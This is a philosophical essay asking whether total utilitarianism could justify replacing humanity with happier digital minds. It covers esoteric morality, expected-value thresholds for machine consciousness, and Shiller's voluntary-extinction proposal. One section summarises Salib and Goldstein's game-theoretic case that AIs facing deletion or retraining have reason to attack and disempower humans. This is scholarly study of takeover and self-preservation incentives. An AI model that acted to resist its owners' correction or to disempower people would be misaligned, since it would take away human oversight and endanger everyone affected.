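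Even if critical thinking gives the right answers, people have reasons not to use it for every decision. They have to learn their principles, and nobody can learn a principle with too many conditions. Hare compared someone who decided every question afresh to a driver who had forgotten how to drive and had to work out at each moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. People also have to act under stress and without much time. And they "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. A man who wants to lie his way out of trouble easily persuades himself that the lie will help him a great deal and harm others very little, when an impartial observer would see that the indirect harms were larger than the gains.

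In *What's Wrong with Killing?* (2011), a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer adds that anger, greed, sexual desire or thoughts of revenge may affect our judgement, and that some of us are not very good at predicting the results of complicated choices.

People will not keep to a principle under such pressures unless they mind breaking it, so Hare disliked the phrase "rule of thumb". An engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels nothing, but a well-brought-up person feels guilty about telling a lie even when she is right to tell it. Hare imagined smuggling a young woman out of East Berlin in his luggage and lying to the guards about its contents. He would be sure he was doing the right thing but would still feel guilty, and he thought he would be a morally worse man if he did not. In his reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, in the volume Frey edited, Hare doubted that anyone could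 bring people up to follow moral principles consistently without giving them a strong aversion to breaking them. If he is right, people cannot reliably follow a rule against killing and also calmly set it aside whenever killing seems to do more good.

### How critical thinking chooses a rule

Intuitions cannot justify themselves, because we can always ask whether our upbringing gave us the right ones. Hare therefore argued that we should use critical thinking to select the principles we follow at the intuitive level. The best principles are those that, if accepted, would lead people to act as much like an archangel as possible.

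Hare's example was the rule that drivers should always wear seat belts. In a few collisions a belt makes things worse, such as when it traps an unconscious driver in a burning car. But if belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 per cent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 per cent, anyone who wants to avoid injury should wear one. Hare thought that philosophers who reject a moral principle because it gives the wrong answer in some bizarre case make the same mistake as drivers who refuse to wear belts because of the burning car. To assess a principle, we have to consider how good or bad its effects would be in each kind of case and how likely that kind of case is.

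Singer compares moral principles to a good tennis coach's instructions. A player who is strongest from the baseline may occasionally win a brilliant point by rushing to the net, but she will lose more points than she wins by ignoring the coach. She will do better not to consider rushing the net at all, except perhaps in carefully defined circumstances. Singer also allows exceptions to moral principles when it is "absolutely plain" that breaking one will have a much better result, but he thinks most people will hardly ever be in that position.

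A good principle may also protect someone when equal concern for everyone involved would favour somebody else. In his reply to Mackie, Hare discusses a man with an overwhelming desire for a woman who only slightly prefers to refuse him. The man's desire would win if only these two desires counted. Hare still gives the woman a right to refuse, because he thinks everyone's interests are best served on the whole if people accept a principle of leaving other people's bodies alone. A right not to be replaced could be justified in the same way. It would protect a woman who has 400 units of happiness ahead of her from being killed to make room for a newcomer who would have 480.

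Suppose people abandoned the rule and killed and replaced someone whenever they were convinced that it would raise total welfare. On the figures from that example, the exchange would gain 80 units each time they were right and lose 400 each time the newcomer's life turned out to contain no happiness on balance. One such failure would cancel five successes, so they would have to be right more than five times in six, or about 83 per cent of the time, for total welfare to rise, even if no killing ever frightened or saddened anyone.

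Few people could expect to do that well. They would have to predict the rest of one life and the whole of another. The victim's depression might lift the following year, and the newcomer would not yet exist at the time of the forecast. They might also have personal reasons for wanting the victim dead.

Harsanyi also compared whole moral codes, but he mostly counted how a code affects what people expect of one another. If nobody knows about the killings, those effects disappear but the mistakes remain.

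### A secret killing

Singer conceded that fear gives no reason against a killing that stays completely secret, so he turned to Hare's rule against killing instead. But other utilitarians had already asked whether secrecy might also be a reason to break a good rule.

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian philosopher who wrote *The Methods of Ethics*, thought a firm rule against killing might sometimes help even when nobody is left to be afraid. In a passage reprinted in *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine*, he observes that an exception to a moral rule may be harmless in itself but still set a dangerous example, because other people will copy it when they shouldn't. The harm depends on how many people hear of it, so it may be right to do in secret what would be wrong to do openly or even recommend to a friend. Sidgwick knew that most people would reject this, and he thought they should go on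 rejecting it, since a general belief that secrecy can excuse wrongdoing would do a lot of damage. He concluded that utilitarians should keep this opinion fairly secret.

Philosophers call this view esoteric morality. In *What's wrong with esoteric morality*, Cholbi defines a moral theory as esoteric if its truth would give some people sufficient reason not to believe it and rely on it in their decisions. Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's version "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He had in mind officials who teach the local people simple rules and privately break them for the general good.

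In *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), de Lazari-Radek and Singer defend Sidgwick. They think that anyone who judges acts by their results has to accept some esoteric morality, and that this does not require the colonial officials' belief in their own superiority. In one of their examples, a general has to deal with a deserter who has two small children. The fixed penalty is life in prison, but only one or two trusted people know what the soldier did. The army would fight less well if it became known that fathers of small children could desert without punishment. The general may be right to give the soldier duties behind the front line and have the records destroyed, provided that nobody finds out.

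De Lazari-Radek and Singer's hardest case is that of a surgeon about to operate on a man's brain. His organs happen to suit four other patients in her hospital, who will all soon die without a transplant. The operation is so risky that nobody would suspect anything if he died. They accept that it would be right for her to kill him. They think this conclusion seems unacceptable because this is a rare case in which an act is right only if it stays perfectly secret.

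They assume, however, that the surgeon knows the secret will be kept and has enough self-discipline not to try it again in riskier circumstances. In *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica*, the Polish version of the article, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2013) add that real doctors do not know this and may have weaknesses. Believing that they could sometimes kill one patient to save others would also encourage arrogance in their profession. It is probably better to tell them, even in private, that no doctor should ever consider killing a patient who wants to live. Hooker, who opposes esoteric morality, notes in *Publicity in morality* that de Lazari-Radek and Singer see strong reasons to avoid it in most circumstances.

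Zuolo doubts that exceptions to the rule against killing would stay rare. He argues that Singer, since becoming a hedonist, has not shown why esoteric morality could not often override the strict ban on killing, and so has not solved the old problem of secret killing. A utilitarian cannot answer him just by denying that moral rules must be suitable for public knowledge, because his argument does not assume that they must be.

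Replacement makes Zuolo's objection much stronger. The surgeon has an opportunity only if four dying patients match a fifth who happens to be having a dangerous operation, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. A secret replacement requires only a death that nobody will question and a newcomer who will be happier than the victim. On the total view, an archangel might find many such opportunities in a community of 1,000. In Singer's example of a justified secret killing, the killing prevents a great deal of misery, but the total view does not limit the exceptions to such cases.

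Hare's best answer is to separate the right act from the act it is rational for a human being to choose. In his account, the right act is the one an archangel would choose, while the rational act is, roughly, the one most likely to be right. He could therefore admit that many secret replacements would be right and still deny that anyone should attempt one. A person who thinks he has found a good opportunity for one has to ask how often people who think so are correct, and he should leave the victim alone unless they are correct more than five times in six.

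Secrecy is likely to make the killer's judgement worse. If he tells nobody about his plan, nobody can check his reasoning, and if the newcomer turns out to be miserable, no court or newspaper will examine what went wrong. He may repeat the mistake for years. Singer allows exceptions when the benefit is absolutely plain, but this condition doesn't help much, because someone who has deceived himself will probably find his own case plain too.

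This is a reasonable defence of the rule, but it does not show that a secret replacement would be wrong. If an archangel killed the woman in the example and created a happier person, Hare would have to say that the archangel had done the right thing. Ewin, who complained that the wrongness of killing a man must have something to do with the man himself, would object to Hare's reason as much as to Singer's. Hare's reason protects the woman only because other people are unreliable, and it would protect her less if they were more competent.

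Esoteric morality also makes it harder for a utilitarian to reassure anyone. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, uses the 2010 article to explain why Singer recommended giving 10 per cent of one's income to the poor after once saying that people should give away everything they could spare. Caplan concludes that Singer still holds the extreme view and hides it because moderation gets better results. In an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker, parts of which Caplan reprinted in *Singer's Noble Lie Revisited*, Singer agreed that the 10 per cent figure could be an example of esoteric morality, though he said he had not endorsed it in recent years and would admit the reasoning to anyone who asked. People could have the same suspicion about a utilitarian's promise not to kill. If a government of total utilitarians announced that it would never replace anyone, citizens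 who had read Sidgwick would not know whether to believe it.

Singer told Walker that secrecy matters because not everyone is a utilitarian. If practically everyone were, he said, you could trust other people to do the most good, and you would want them to break a promise to you whenever that did more good. By the same reasoning, a convinced utilitarian would want others to replace her whenever that raised total welfare. She would still have reason to prefer a rule against replacing people, because other utilitarians could misjudge when doing so would raise total welfare.

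### One decision about everybody

In his lecture, Hare discusses lies, promises and the killing of individuals, but not the replacement of a whole population. His theory still supplies arguments on both sides.

Part of the argument against applying the rule is that people chose it, through critical thinking, for ordinary life. According to Lebon's thesis *Hare and Moral Thinking*, Hare holds that people should think critically when they are choosing their principles, when those principles conflict, or when a situation is new to them. Replacing everyone would be new. Hare could support the rule about seat belts with statistics from many collisions, but nobody has statistics on what happens when a population is replaced.

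People would not have to hurry the decision either. A tennis player has less than a second to decide whether to run to the net, and a man caught in a lie doesn't have much longer. People deciding whether to replace humanity could take decades, commission research, and pay opponents to look for mistakes in it.

If Hare is right about a similar case, the horror almost everyone would feel at the idea of replacing everyone is not good evidence against it. Hare discusses a sheriff who can do the most good by hanging an innocent man, because nobody will ever discover that he was innocent. Hare thinks decent people should be appalled by this, since a strong aversion to killing the innocent leads them to act well in the situations they are likely to face. For the same reason, he does not treat their reaction as good evidence about a situation they will never face.

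A utilitarian also cannot disregard the case just because it is improbable. Under Hare's method, we weigh the probability of a case against the size of its effects, and here the effects would be enormous. If a replacement adds 80 units for each place in the population, then replacing 8 billion people adds 640 billion units. A rule that prevented a successful replacement would prevent that gain.

Hare did apply his theory to whole societies on other subjects. According to *Slaves and Citizens* (2009), he imagined a land called Juba, where a benevolent elite runs slave plantations for the good of all and forbids cruel punishments. People from a neighbouring island, who are free but poor, regularly try to become slaves there. Hare thought it would be right not to abolish slavery in Juba. But he thought such a place was very unlikely to exist, because real masters would not treat their slaves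 humanely and so much power would gradually corrupt them. His objection to actual slavery therefore relied on how human beings behave.

A similar approach to replacement would ask who would decide, and whether they would be likely to get it right. Planners who were going to die with everyone else would have a selfish reason to reject the plan, so if their reasoning was biased, it might well favour keeping people alive. But they might exempt themselves, own the company building the successors, or be too proud of what they had made to judge it fairly. If the successors were artificial and already existed, they might be advising the planners, and they would stand to inherit everything. Having decades to think would remove the excuse of haste, but it would not make any of these parties impartial, and they might just use the time to produce better arguments for what they already wanted.

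The planners would also have no chance to learn from failure. A government can repeal a law that proves harmful, and Hare expected people to improve their principles by criticising them in the light of experience. After a mistaken replacement, the people who could have recognised the mistake would be dead, and if their successors felt nothing, nobody would be left to correct it.

### How sure would the planners have to be?

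The most serious mistake with digital successors would be to create beings that were not conscious. Scientists and philosophers have no agreed test for consciousness in machines. A digital mind might describe happiness convincingly because it had learnt from human descriptions, and nobody could tell from its description alone whether it felt any.

Suppose the successors would have 12 units of happiness a year if they were conscious and none if they were not, and let *p* be the probability that they are conscious. The people they would replace have 10 units a year. In expectation, the two populations are equally happy when

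12*p* = 10, or *p* = 10/12 ≈ 0.83

These are the same five-to-one odds as for a single replacement. If *p* is 0.8, the successors can expect only 9.6 units a year, so replacement loses 0.4 units a year for each place in the population. Over 40 years, the loss is 16 units per place, or 16,000 for the community of 1,000. A replacement that planners believe will probably succeed can therefore still carry an expected loss.

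The possibility of suffering raises the standard further. Suppose the successors have a 0.85 chance of being happy at 12 units a year, a 0.1 chance of feeling nothing, and a 0.05 chance of suffering at −12 units a year because something goes wrong. Happiness then adds 10.2 units to the expected total. Suffering subtracts 0.6, which reduces the total to 9.6 and turns a small expected gain into a loss.

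However, this protection weakens as the successors' possible happiness increases. The table shows the probability of their being conscious at which the replacement would break even, ignoring the risk of suffering.

| Successors' happiness per year, if conscious | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 10.1 | 0.99 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.10 |

If the successors might have 100 units a year, a total utilitarian who multiplies happiness by probability should replace everyone even if there is an 80 per cent chance that the successors will feel nothing. The expected total is 20 units a year for each place, twice what people have now. Most people would think it reckless to take a four in five chance of ending all happiness on Earth. A utilitarian can reply that we should be suspicious of anyone who promises ten times our happiness. This is a good reason to lower the estimate of *p*,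 but the result changes only if the estimate falls below 0.1.

Because a replacement is irreversible, it can be better to wait even when *p* is above the break-even point. Suppose the planners think there is a 0.9 chance that successors with 12 units a year would be conscious, and that ten more years of research would settle the question. If they count only the next 40 years, replacing everyone now has an expected gain of 0.8 units a year, or 32 units per place. If they wait and then go ahead only if the successors prove to be conscious, they have a 0.9 chance of gaining 2 units a year for the remaining 30 years:

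0.9 × 2 × 30 = 54

Waiting is better by 22 units per place, because it avoids the one in ten chance of losing everything. On these figures, waiting up to about 22 years for a definite answer would be worthwhile. If the planners counted the next 1,000 years, waiting more than 500 years would be worthwhile. A longer future makes fear count for less, since the fear ends and the gain continues, but it increases the value of avoiding a permanent mistake.

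This argument for delay assumes that people do not know what the planners are considering. If they knew, and fear lowered each person's welfare by 3 units a year, ten years of waiting would reduce the expected gain by 30 units, from 54 to 24. That is less than the 32 units the planners could expect from replacing everyone immediately and without warning. The argument also assumes that research can answer the question. If research could never move the planners from a probability of 0.9, waiting would achieve nothing and, on the total view, they should go ahead.

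Even if all these calculations are examples of critical thinking, a firm rule adds an allowance for mistakes in the estimate itself. Suppose the planners put the probability at 0.9, but groups this confident about such questions turn out to be right only eight times in ten. The planners expect to gain 0.8 units a year per place, but they should expect to lose 0.4. They may have no way of noticing this, because whatever made them overconfident could also affect how they check their work. A rule against killing everyone, or at least a standard of proof much stricter than 0.83, could protect them from this mistake.

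How much the rule helps therefore depends on how much the planners could still get wrong. While the successors' consciousness is as uncertain as it is now, even a utilitarian who gives fear no weight has strong reason to forbid a replacement that promises a modest improvement. If research raised the probability that they would be conscious to 0.99, then by the 40-year calculation it would be worth waiting only about two more years to remove the remaining doubt. If reliable tests showed that the successors were conscious and happier than we are, and impartial judges had checked the results, the planners would be nearly in the position of Hare's archangel. The rule exists because people fall short of him, so it would then give the planners hardly any reason to spare anyone.

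## Would a slow and voluntary transition avoid the fear?

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (Shiller, 2017) proposes that people stop having children, live out their lives and leave the Earth to digital successors. A rule against killing does not forbid this plan, because it kills nobody. Bentham's alarm is the fear of suffering what some victim has suffered, and this plan has no victims. It also needs no secrecy, since it depends on people agreeing to it. But people can dread the end of humanity without expecting anyone to kill them, and under this plan they would live with that dread for the rest of their lives.

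### Shiller's argument

Shiller assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness. He also assumes that leaving out our faults will be comparatively easy. Evolution shaped people to survive rather than to be happy, so they age, want things they cannot have and treat one another cruelly, but designers would not have to copy these traits.

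He then defends what he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, which holds that we should make future generations much better off when the sacrifice to us would be comparatively small, even if different beings will exist as a result. The last clause is needed because large policies affect who is born. A better climate policy would not have made the people who grow up on a badly overheated planet happier, since other people would have existed instead. Most of us still think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain. Shiller argues that it must be wrong because it leads to less well-being overall, and that this is equally a reason to choose more well-being when we can. He adds that nearly every policy has both good and bad effects on the distant future, so if only the bad ones counted, we might have to reject policies that did far more good than harm.

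Human lives are far from the best possible, and they use a lot of land, food and energy. Shiller concludes that if the same resources could support artificial beings with much better lives, we should let humanity die out and give them the resources. He calls this the Artificial Replacement Thesis.

He does not want anyone to force this on people who object, and he is not asking anyone to commit suicide. Humanity could end when one generation has artificial children instead of biological ones, or it could dwindle over several generations. He leaves open whether we have a duty to do this, and says only that it would be good and decent. He also admits that a sceptic could treat the paper as a reason to reject one of its assumptions.

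### A long warning

Shiller's principle applies only when present people would sacrifice comparatively little, so he accepts that humanity would have to be able to die out "in relative comfort". If the last generations would be miserable, his argument does not support replacing them. A total utilitarian sets no such condition and subtracts their distress from the total.

Suppose that nobody in the community of 1,000 has children and everyone lives out the remaining 40 years. A successor with 12 units of welfare a year then takes each place, where a human child would have had 10. If the prospect lowers each person's welfare by 3 units a year, the loss is 120 units per place, and a successor's extra 2 units a year take 60 years to make it up. When officials gave five years' warning and then killed everyone, the same distress came to only 15 units per place. The gentler plan causes eight times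 as much distress because people live with it for 40 years instead of five.

A slow transition also delays the successors by 35 years. A total utilitarian who was certain that the successors would be happier would therefore prefer the killing, unless the deaths or the resistance to them did enough harm to outweigh the benefit of an earlier start. Shiller's ban on force needs another justification, such as respect for people's wishes or Hare's doubts that anyone could be so certain.

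"Comparatively low" can also mean two different things. If it means low compared with the benefit to the successors, any amount of misery counts as low when the future is long enough. Even if the last humans lost all of their happiness, 400 units each, the loss would be only a fifth of what the successors would gain over 1,000 years. Shiller's remark about comfort suggests that he instead wants the last humans to have good lives by ordinary standards, which is much harder to guarantee.

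### Whose choice would it be?

Shiller would let anyone who wanted natural children have them. Knutsson notes that extinction would require childlessness on a scale that might be unrealistic. Suppose nine in ten members of a community of 1,000 choose artificial children, and the rest have enough biological children to replace themselves. The next biological generation numbers 100. If each later generation chooses in the same proportions, the number falls to 10 and then to 1. If the biological children all want biological children, as their parents did, it stays at 100.

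Shiller could accept some of this, since he would allow small communities of humans to remain for the sake of diversity, but he has only token numbers in mind. To get from 100 people to a handful, somebody would have to make parenthood harder, perhaps by taxing it or closing maternity wards. Parents would then have reason to worry about what officials would do next, and the fear the plan was supposed to avoid would return. An entirely voluntary transition would probably cause much less fear, partly because it might never be completed.

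People could still be made worse off by other people's choices, even if they had no objection to them. For example, a woman who decides to have a child can't ensure that enough other people will do the same for her child to have classmates.

### Losing the future

Shiller grants that one might imagine the last humans in anguish, despair and loneliness, but answers that they need not be, because they would have each other and their artificial progeny for company. This is a fair answer to loneliness. Successors could also nurse the last old people and keep the power stations running. It is less clear that company would prevent despair, because people might despair over losing the future even if they weren't lonely.

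In *On becoming extinct*, Lenman (2002) argues that from an impersonal point of view it does not matter exactly when humanity ends. Shiller cites the paper in support of his view, but Handfield, in *A good exit*, sets out another of its arguments that causes trouble for Shiller. Lenman compares the last generation to people who planned to have children and then discover that they cannot. Many of people's projects need later generations to continue them. A generation with no heirs would see these projects stop early, and would feel the loss even if every member lived to be 90.

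The philosopher Samuel Scheffler develops a similar idea in *The Afterlife*, the lecture behind his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death. He first imagines that everyone knows the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after they die. People would be horrified partly because their loved ones would die early, so he turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and no one has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody in the novel has to die early, but Scheffler still finds it plausible that such a world would suffer from "widespread apathy, anomie, and despair", and that its institutions would decay.

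Some projects would lose their point because they could no longer succeed. A cancer researcher may be working towards a treatment that is decades away. Novelists often write for readers they will never meet, and people who keep up a religious or national tradition want it to outlast them. James imagines people losing interest even in food, music and sex. The government in her novel opens pornography shops to keep interest in sex alive, in case the infertility proves temporary. Scheffler is more cautious about pleasures like these and thinks people's reactions might vary. His "afterlife conjecture" is only that people would lose confidence in many of their activities.

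He contrasts it with the fact that everyone now alive will be dead fairly soon. This hardly troubles anyone, and world leaders don't treat it as a crisis. People can apparently bear the deaths of everyone they know, at least in the ordinary course of things, more easily than the thought that nobody will come after them.

Scheffler admits that all this is speculation, and a novelist has reason to make her world bleak. People in the last generation might find plenty to do looking after one another. If they lost 1 unit a year instead of 3, the loss in the example would fall from 120 units per place to 40. But Shiller's argument depends on his claim that they need not despair, which is also a guess.

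A total utilitarian might reply that some generation has to be last. Handfield points out that the universe will eventually become too cold and dark for life, so in every possible history some generation's projects stop early. If so, replacing humanity now might only bring forward a loss that would have happened anyway. This reply works only if the successors do not mind when their own time runs out. If they do, both humanity and its successors suffer the loss, whereas without replacement only humanity would.

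Handfield also argues that each final generation has a reason to put off the end. Delay would benefit its members. It would not make the later people who became the last generation worse off, because without the delay they would never exist. A total utilitarian cannot use this argument, because on the total view, the happiness and misery of people who might never have existed count just as much as anyone else's.

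### Successors as heirs

Scheffler's examples concern a world that nobody inherits, while Shiller's humans would have heirs of a sort. An essay on Scheffler published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, defines the collective afterlife as the continued existence of "human-like beings" in conditions roughly like ours. Digital minds could meet this definition if they were enough like us. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that it is unclear what "humanity" means, and that what people count as its extinction often depends on what they value about it. Someone who values reason and art might see successors as a continuation of humanity, but someone who values the human body or her own family line probably would not.

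Successors would preserve the point of some projects better than others. They could read the last human novels and finish the last human proofs. They would have little use for a cure for cancer, so a researcher could help only the patients who were left. Traditions are harder to judge. Scheffler thinks people take comfort in the survival of their group partly because they can imagine being socially at home in the future. A Welsh speaker might feel this about digital minds who spoke Welsh to one another and argued about Welsh poetry, but hardly about a museum that stored recordings of the language.

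The improvements that justify replacement could make this comfort less likely. Shiller wants beings who are free of many human limitations and whose lives are much better than ours. The more they differed from us, the less reason they might have to continue what we had started. For example, beings who could write better novels in an afternoon might not want ours. Designers could make successors who loved human culture, but this would reduce the gain from replacement if the successors would have enjoyed spending that time on something else more. If keeping up human traditions reduced each successor's happiness by half a unit a year, the advantage over human children would fall from 2 units to 1.5. On the figures above, this loss would be worth accepting only if it saved the last humans enough distress. Over 1,000 years it would add up to 500 units per place, more than all the happiness the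 last humans had left.

A hedonist could provide the same comfort with a false promise. Handfield observes that Scheffler's argument may require that humanity really have a future, not just that people believe it has one. For a hedonist, who counts only what people feel, the belief is enough. The planners could promise that the successors would treasure human culture, then let them abandon it once the last human had died. But that plan would be dishonest, and people who suspected this would not feel comforted.

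### Distress that education could remove

John Harris thought people might need a long period of education or propaganda before they accepted his organ lottery. Planners might use the same methods to persuade people to accept the end of humanity. Shiller finds it understandable that creatures attached to their own existence hesitate to accept his conclusion, but he compares their bias to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. This raises the question of whether the distress should count if it is only a prejudice.

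Bernard Williams discussed feelings of this kind in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (Smart and Williams 1973). He imagined a racial minority that does the rest of society no harm, and a majority so prejudiced that just knowing the minority is there makes them very uncomfortable. If the majority is large and its discomfort severe, a utilitarian calculation may favour removing the minority. A utilitarian could avoid this result by refusing to count discomfort that people feel only because they hold views that are irrational by utilitarian standards.

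Williams showed that this refusal would have other consequences. In his example, Jim, a traveller in South America, finds a captain about to have 20 captives shot. The captain offers to release 19 of them if Jim will shoot the other one. On a utilitarian view Jim should accept, so any guilt he feels afterwards is irrational and would not count. The same would apply to someone horrified by the end of humanity. If replacement would be best without counting anyone's horror, the horror rests on a mistake, and the utilitarian may ignore it.

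Whether utilitarians should count distress that depends on a moral belief matters more for Shiller's plan than for a violent one. People fear a killer whatever moral theory they hold, but a peaceful transition removes that fear. Much of the remaining distress would come from the belief that humanity ought to continue, which a total utilitarian may call a prejudice. A utilitarian who ignored such distress could conclude that a peaceful transition does almost no psychological harm.

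Classical utilitarians cannot easily discount distress because it rests on a mistake. Williams himself says that their doctrine takes every form of unhappiness into account, and Bentham counted even the terror of people who feared a conspiracy that did not exist. Some of the distress also involves no mistake. A researcher who grieves because her work will no longer help future patients is right about the facts, and a utilitarian would agree that the work has become less useful.

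However, a utilitarian who gives the distress its full weight has a good reason to get rid of it. Suppose that an education programme lowers each person's welfare by 10 units but reduces their distress from 3 units a year to 1. Over 40 years it saves each person 80 units, a net gain of 70. A harmless drug might remove the distress with an even smaller loss of welfare.

Williams thought that this view of feelings leaves out what they mean. Jim's reluctance expresses his thought that killing the captive would be wrong. If he comes to see the reluctance as just an unpleasant experience, he has stopped asking whether that thought is true. Similarly, planners who offered treatment to everyone who objected to replacement might calm them without answering their objections.

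A more practical reason for a utilitarian to be cautious is that the objectors might be right. The successors might not be conscious, or the promise not to use force might not last. Distress makes people look for such problems, and propaganda that relieved it would stop them looking. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that ideas in favour of replacement may spread because they make the prospect less uncomfortable. Someone who thinks humans are cruel and stupid, for example, has less reason to dread their replacement. An idea that spreads for this reason could still be true, but its popularity would be poor evidence that people had examined it.

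Williams also argued that a right act can set a harmful precedent only through confusion, because anyone who copies it wrongly has overlooked some difference between the two situations. But he accepted that the effect can be real. If one country freely chose to let its population dwindle, another government might cite that choice while pressing an unwanted minority not to have children. The first country's choice could therefore give people elsewhere reason to fear, even if it were harmless in itself.

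### Reasons to strike first

Shiller rules out force by those who want replacement, but people who fear it may use force to stop it, and the successors may anticipate this.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein study a related conflict in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI systems that are about as capable as people and have goals their owners do not share. Under present law such a system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it. The system therefore has a reason to disable its owner, along with any government that would take the owner's side. Each side can attack, which means trying to disempower the other for good, or ignore the other and get on with its own goals. Salib and Goldstein use these payoffs:

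| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the same prisoner's dilemma that two traders faced when each could cheat the other, with different numbers. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The traders could avoid this outcome because each could punish cheating in the next round. That is much harder here, because a successful attack leaves nobody to punish the attacker.

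Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. In one version of their game, this prevents war because AIs get 1,500 by obeying, more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting, and humans keep 3,500. But the result is fragile. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000, giving up the 1,000 needed to satisfy the AIs would leave humans with 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AIs alone. AIs would also doubt that the protections would last, since they burden humans and bring them little in return.

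In Shiller's transition, the humans would eventually need such a promise. The last of them would depend on the successors to let them live out their lives on land and energy that the successors could use. This promise too would protect against the worst outcome, and the stronger side would again have to give something up. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that both sides gain more from years of trade than from war. But a shrinking and ageing human population would have less and less to sell. On the other hand, the successors would have less to gain from an attack because they would soon inherit everything anyway, so patient successors might well keep the promise.

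People might act before they knew how a slow transition would turn out. Salib and Goldstein describe the "Thucydides Trap", in which a power that expects to lose its lead has a reason to attack while it is still ahead. Humans would be in that position, because they would be strongest at the start of the transition and weaker every year after that.

An example shows how distress makes this worse. Suppose each person has 40 years left at 10 units a year. An immediate attack on the successors has a 0.8 chance of success and costs each survivor 60 units. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Attacking is then worth

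0.8 × (400 − 60) = 272

If people keep the peace, each gets 400 units, or only 100 if the successors break their promise after ten years. Peace is the better choice as long as people think the chance of betrayal is below about 43 per cent. Now suppose that the prospect of extinction takes 3 units a year from each person, and that victory would remove that prospect. Peace is then worth 280 units without a betrayal and 70 with one, and attacking becomes the better choice once people think the chance of betrayal is above about 4 per cent.

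The figures are invented, and each person would have a selfish reason to let others do the fighting. Still, the example shows how misery that seems to be outweighed in the total could help start a war whose harm would not be outweighed. Planners therefore also have a practical reason to care whether the last humans are content. Kindly successors who saw these incentives would have to worry about being attacked, and might take precautions that looked to humans like preparations to attack them.

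### Alarm and advocacy in 2025 and 2026

Surveys suggest that many people already think AI could end humanity, but that few treat this as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters that the magazine *The Argument* conducted from 29 May to 3 June. Twenty-seven per cent said that AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. A quarter of respondents thought extinction likely but did not name AI as one of their top two issues.

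Other surveys find broader unease. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 52 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. The mainly concerned share rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to 52 per cent in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Much of the worry is about work. In the same survey, 71 per cent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Job loss was the most common fear in a YouGov survey of 51,993 Americans for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*.

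These answers are a poor guide to how people would feel about a planned transition. None of the questions was about one, and a person can tick "likely" without feeling much. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) covers a YouGov poll for Yahoo in which 61 per cent also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. People may not hold such views firmly, or they may have got used to the danger, as Nozick thought people might. An announced date or a ban on having children could quickly change how they feel.

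Some anger about AI has already turned violent. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026) mentions a petrol bomb thrown at the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and shots fired at the home of a politician who had supported a data centre. Sun, who writes about the AI industry, connects such attacks with resentment of corporate power. The attacks show that a few people will use violence over AI even when much less than humanity's replacement is at stake, though they don't show that anyone was fighting to prevent that replacement.

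Some people openly welcome successors. In September 2025 the market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. According to the Vox article *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson. Faggella does not welcome every successor, and his interview with NonZero Newsletter (2026) covers outcomes to avoid as well as the traits of a worthy one.

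Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work in AI, has compared AIs to children. In a *Wall Street Journal* essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price describes asking Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA. He also asked whether parents would want a button that could turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Someone deciding whether to agree to a slow transition might well want such a button, because without it she would have no way to stop the transition if she later changed her mind.

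## Would the successors fear being replaced in their turn?

Human fear of replacement ends with the last human, whether humanity dies in a day or over several generations. But if the successors are persons in Singer's sense, they know that they have a future and that something could cut it short. They would also know that they have the Earth because someone decided to replace a less happy population with a happier one, and that someone could replace them for the same reason once a still happier kind of mind was possible.

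Killing everyone at once leaves no survivors to feel the alarm Bentham described, but the successors can learn of the killing and worry that they will be next. Neither Bentham nor Singer considered this case, though what they say about fear applies to it.

Bentham's account of danger also applies, since the first replacement would set an example for later ones. In *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act*, he divides both alarm and danger by whether the same agent might act again or others might copy him. Planners who died with everyone else could not act again, but they would have shown that replacement was possible and left their methods behind. A total utilitarian would welcome further successful replacements, so the example counts against the first one mainly because it would frighten the successors.

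How much the successors feared being replaced would depend on the reason the planners had given for replacing humans. Suppose the reason was that human lives fell below a fixed standard of 11 units of welfare a year. Successors with 12 units could then see the end of humanity as no threat to themselves. But a total utilitarian cannot sincerely reassure them this way. The reason for replacing people who had 10 units was that others could have 12, and it applies equally to people with 12 when others could have 14.

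### What their insecurity would cost

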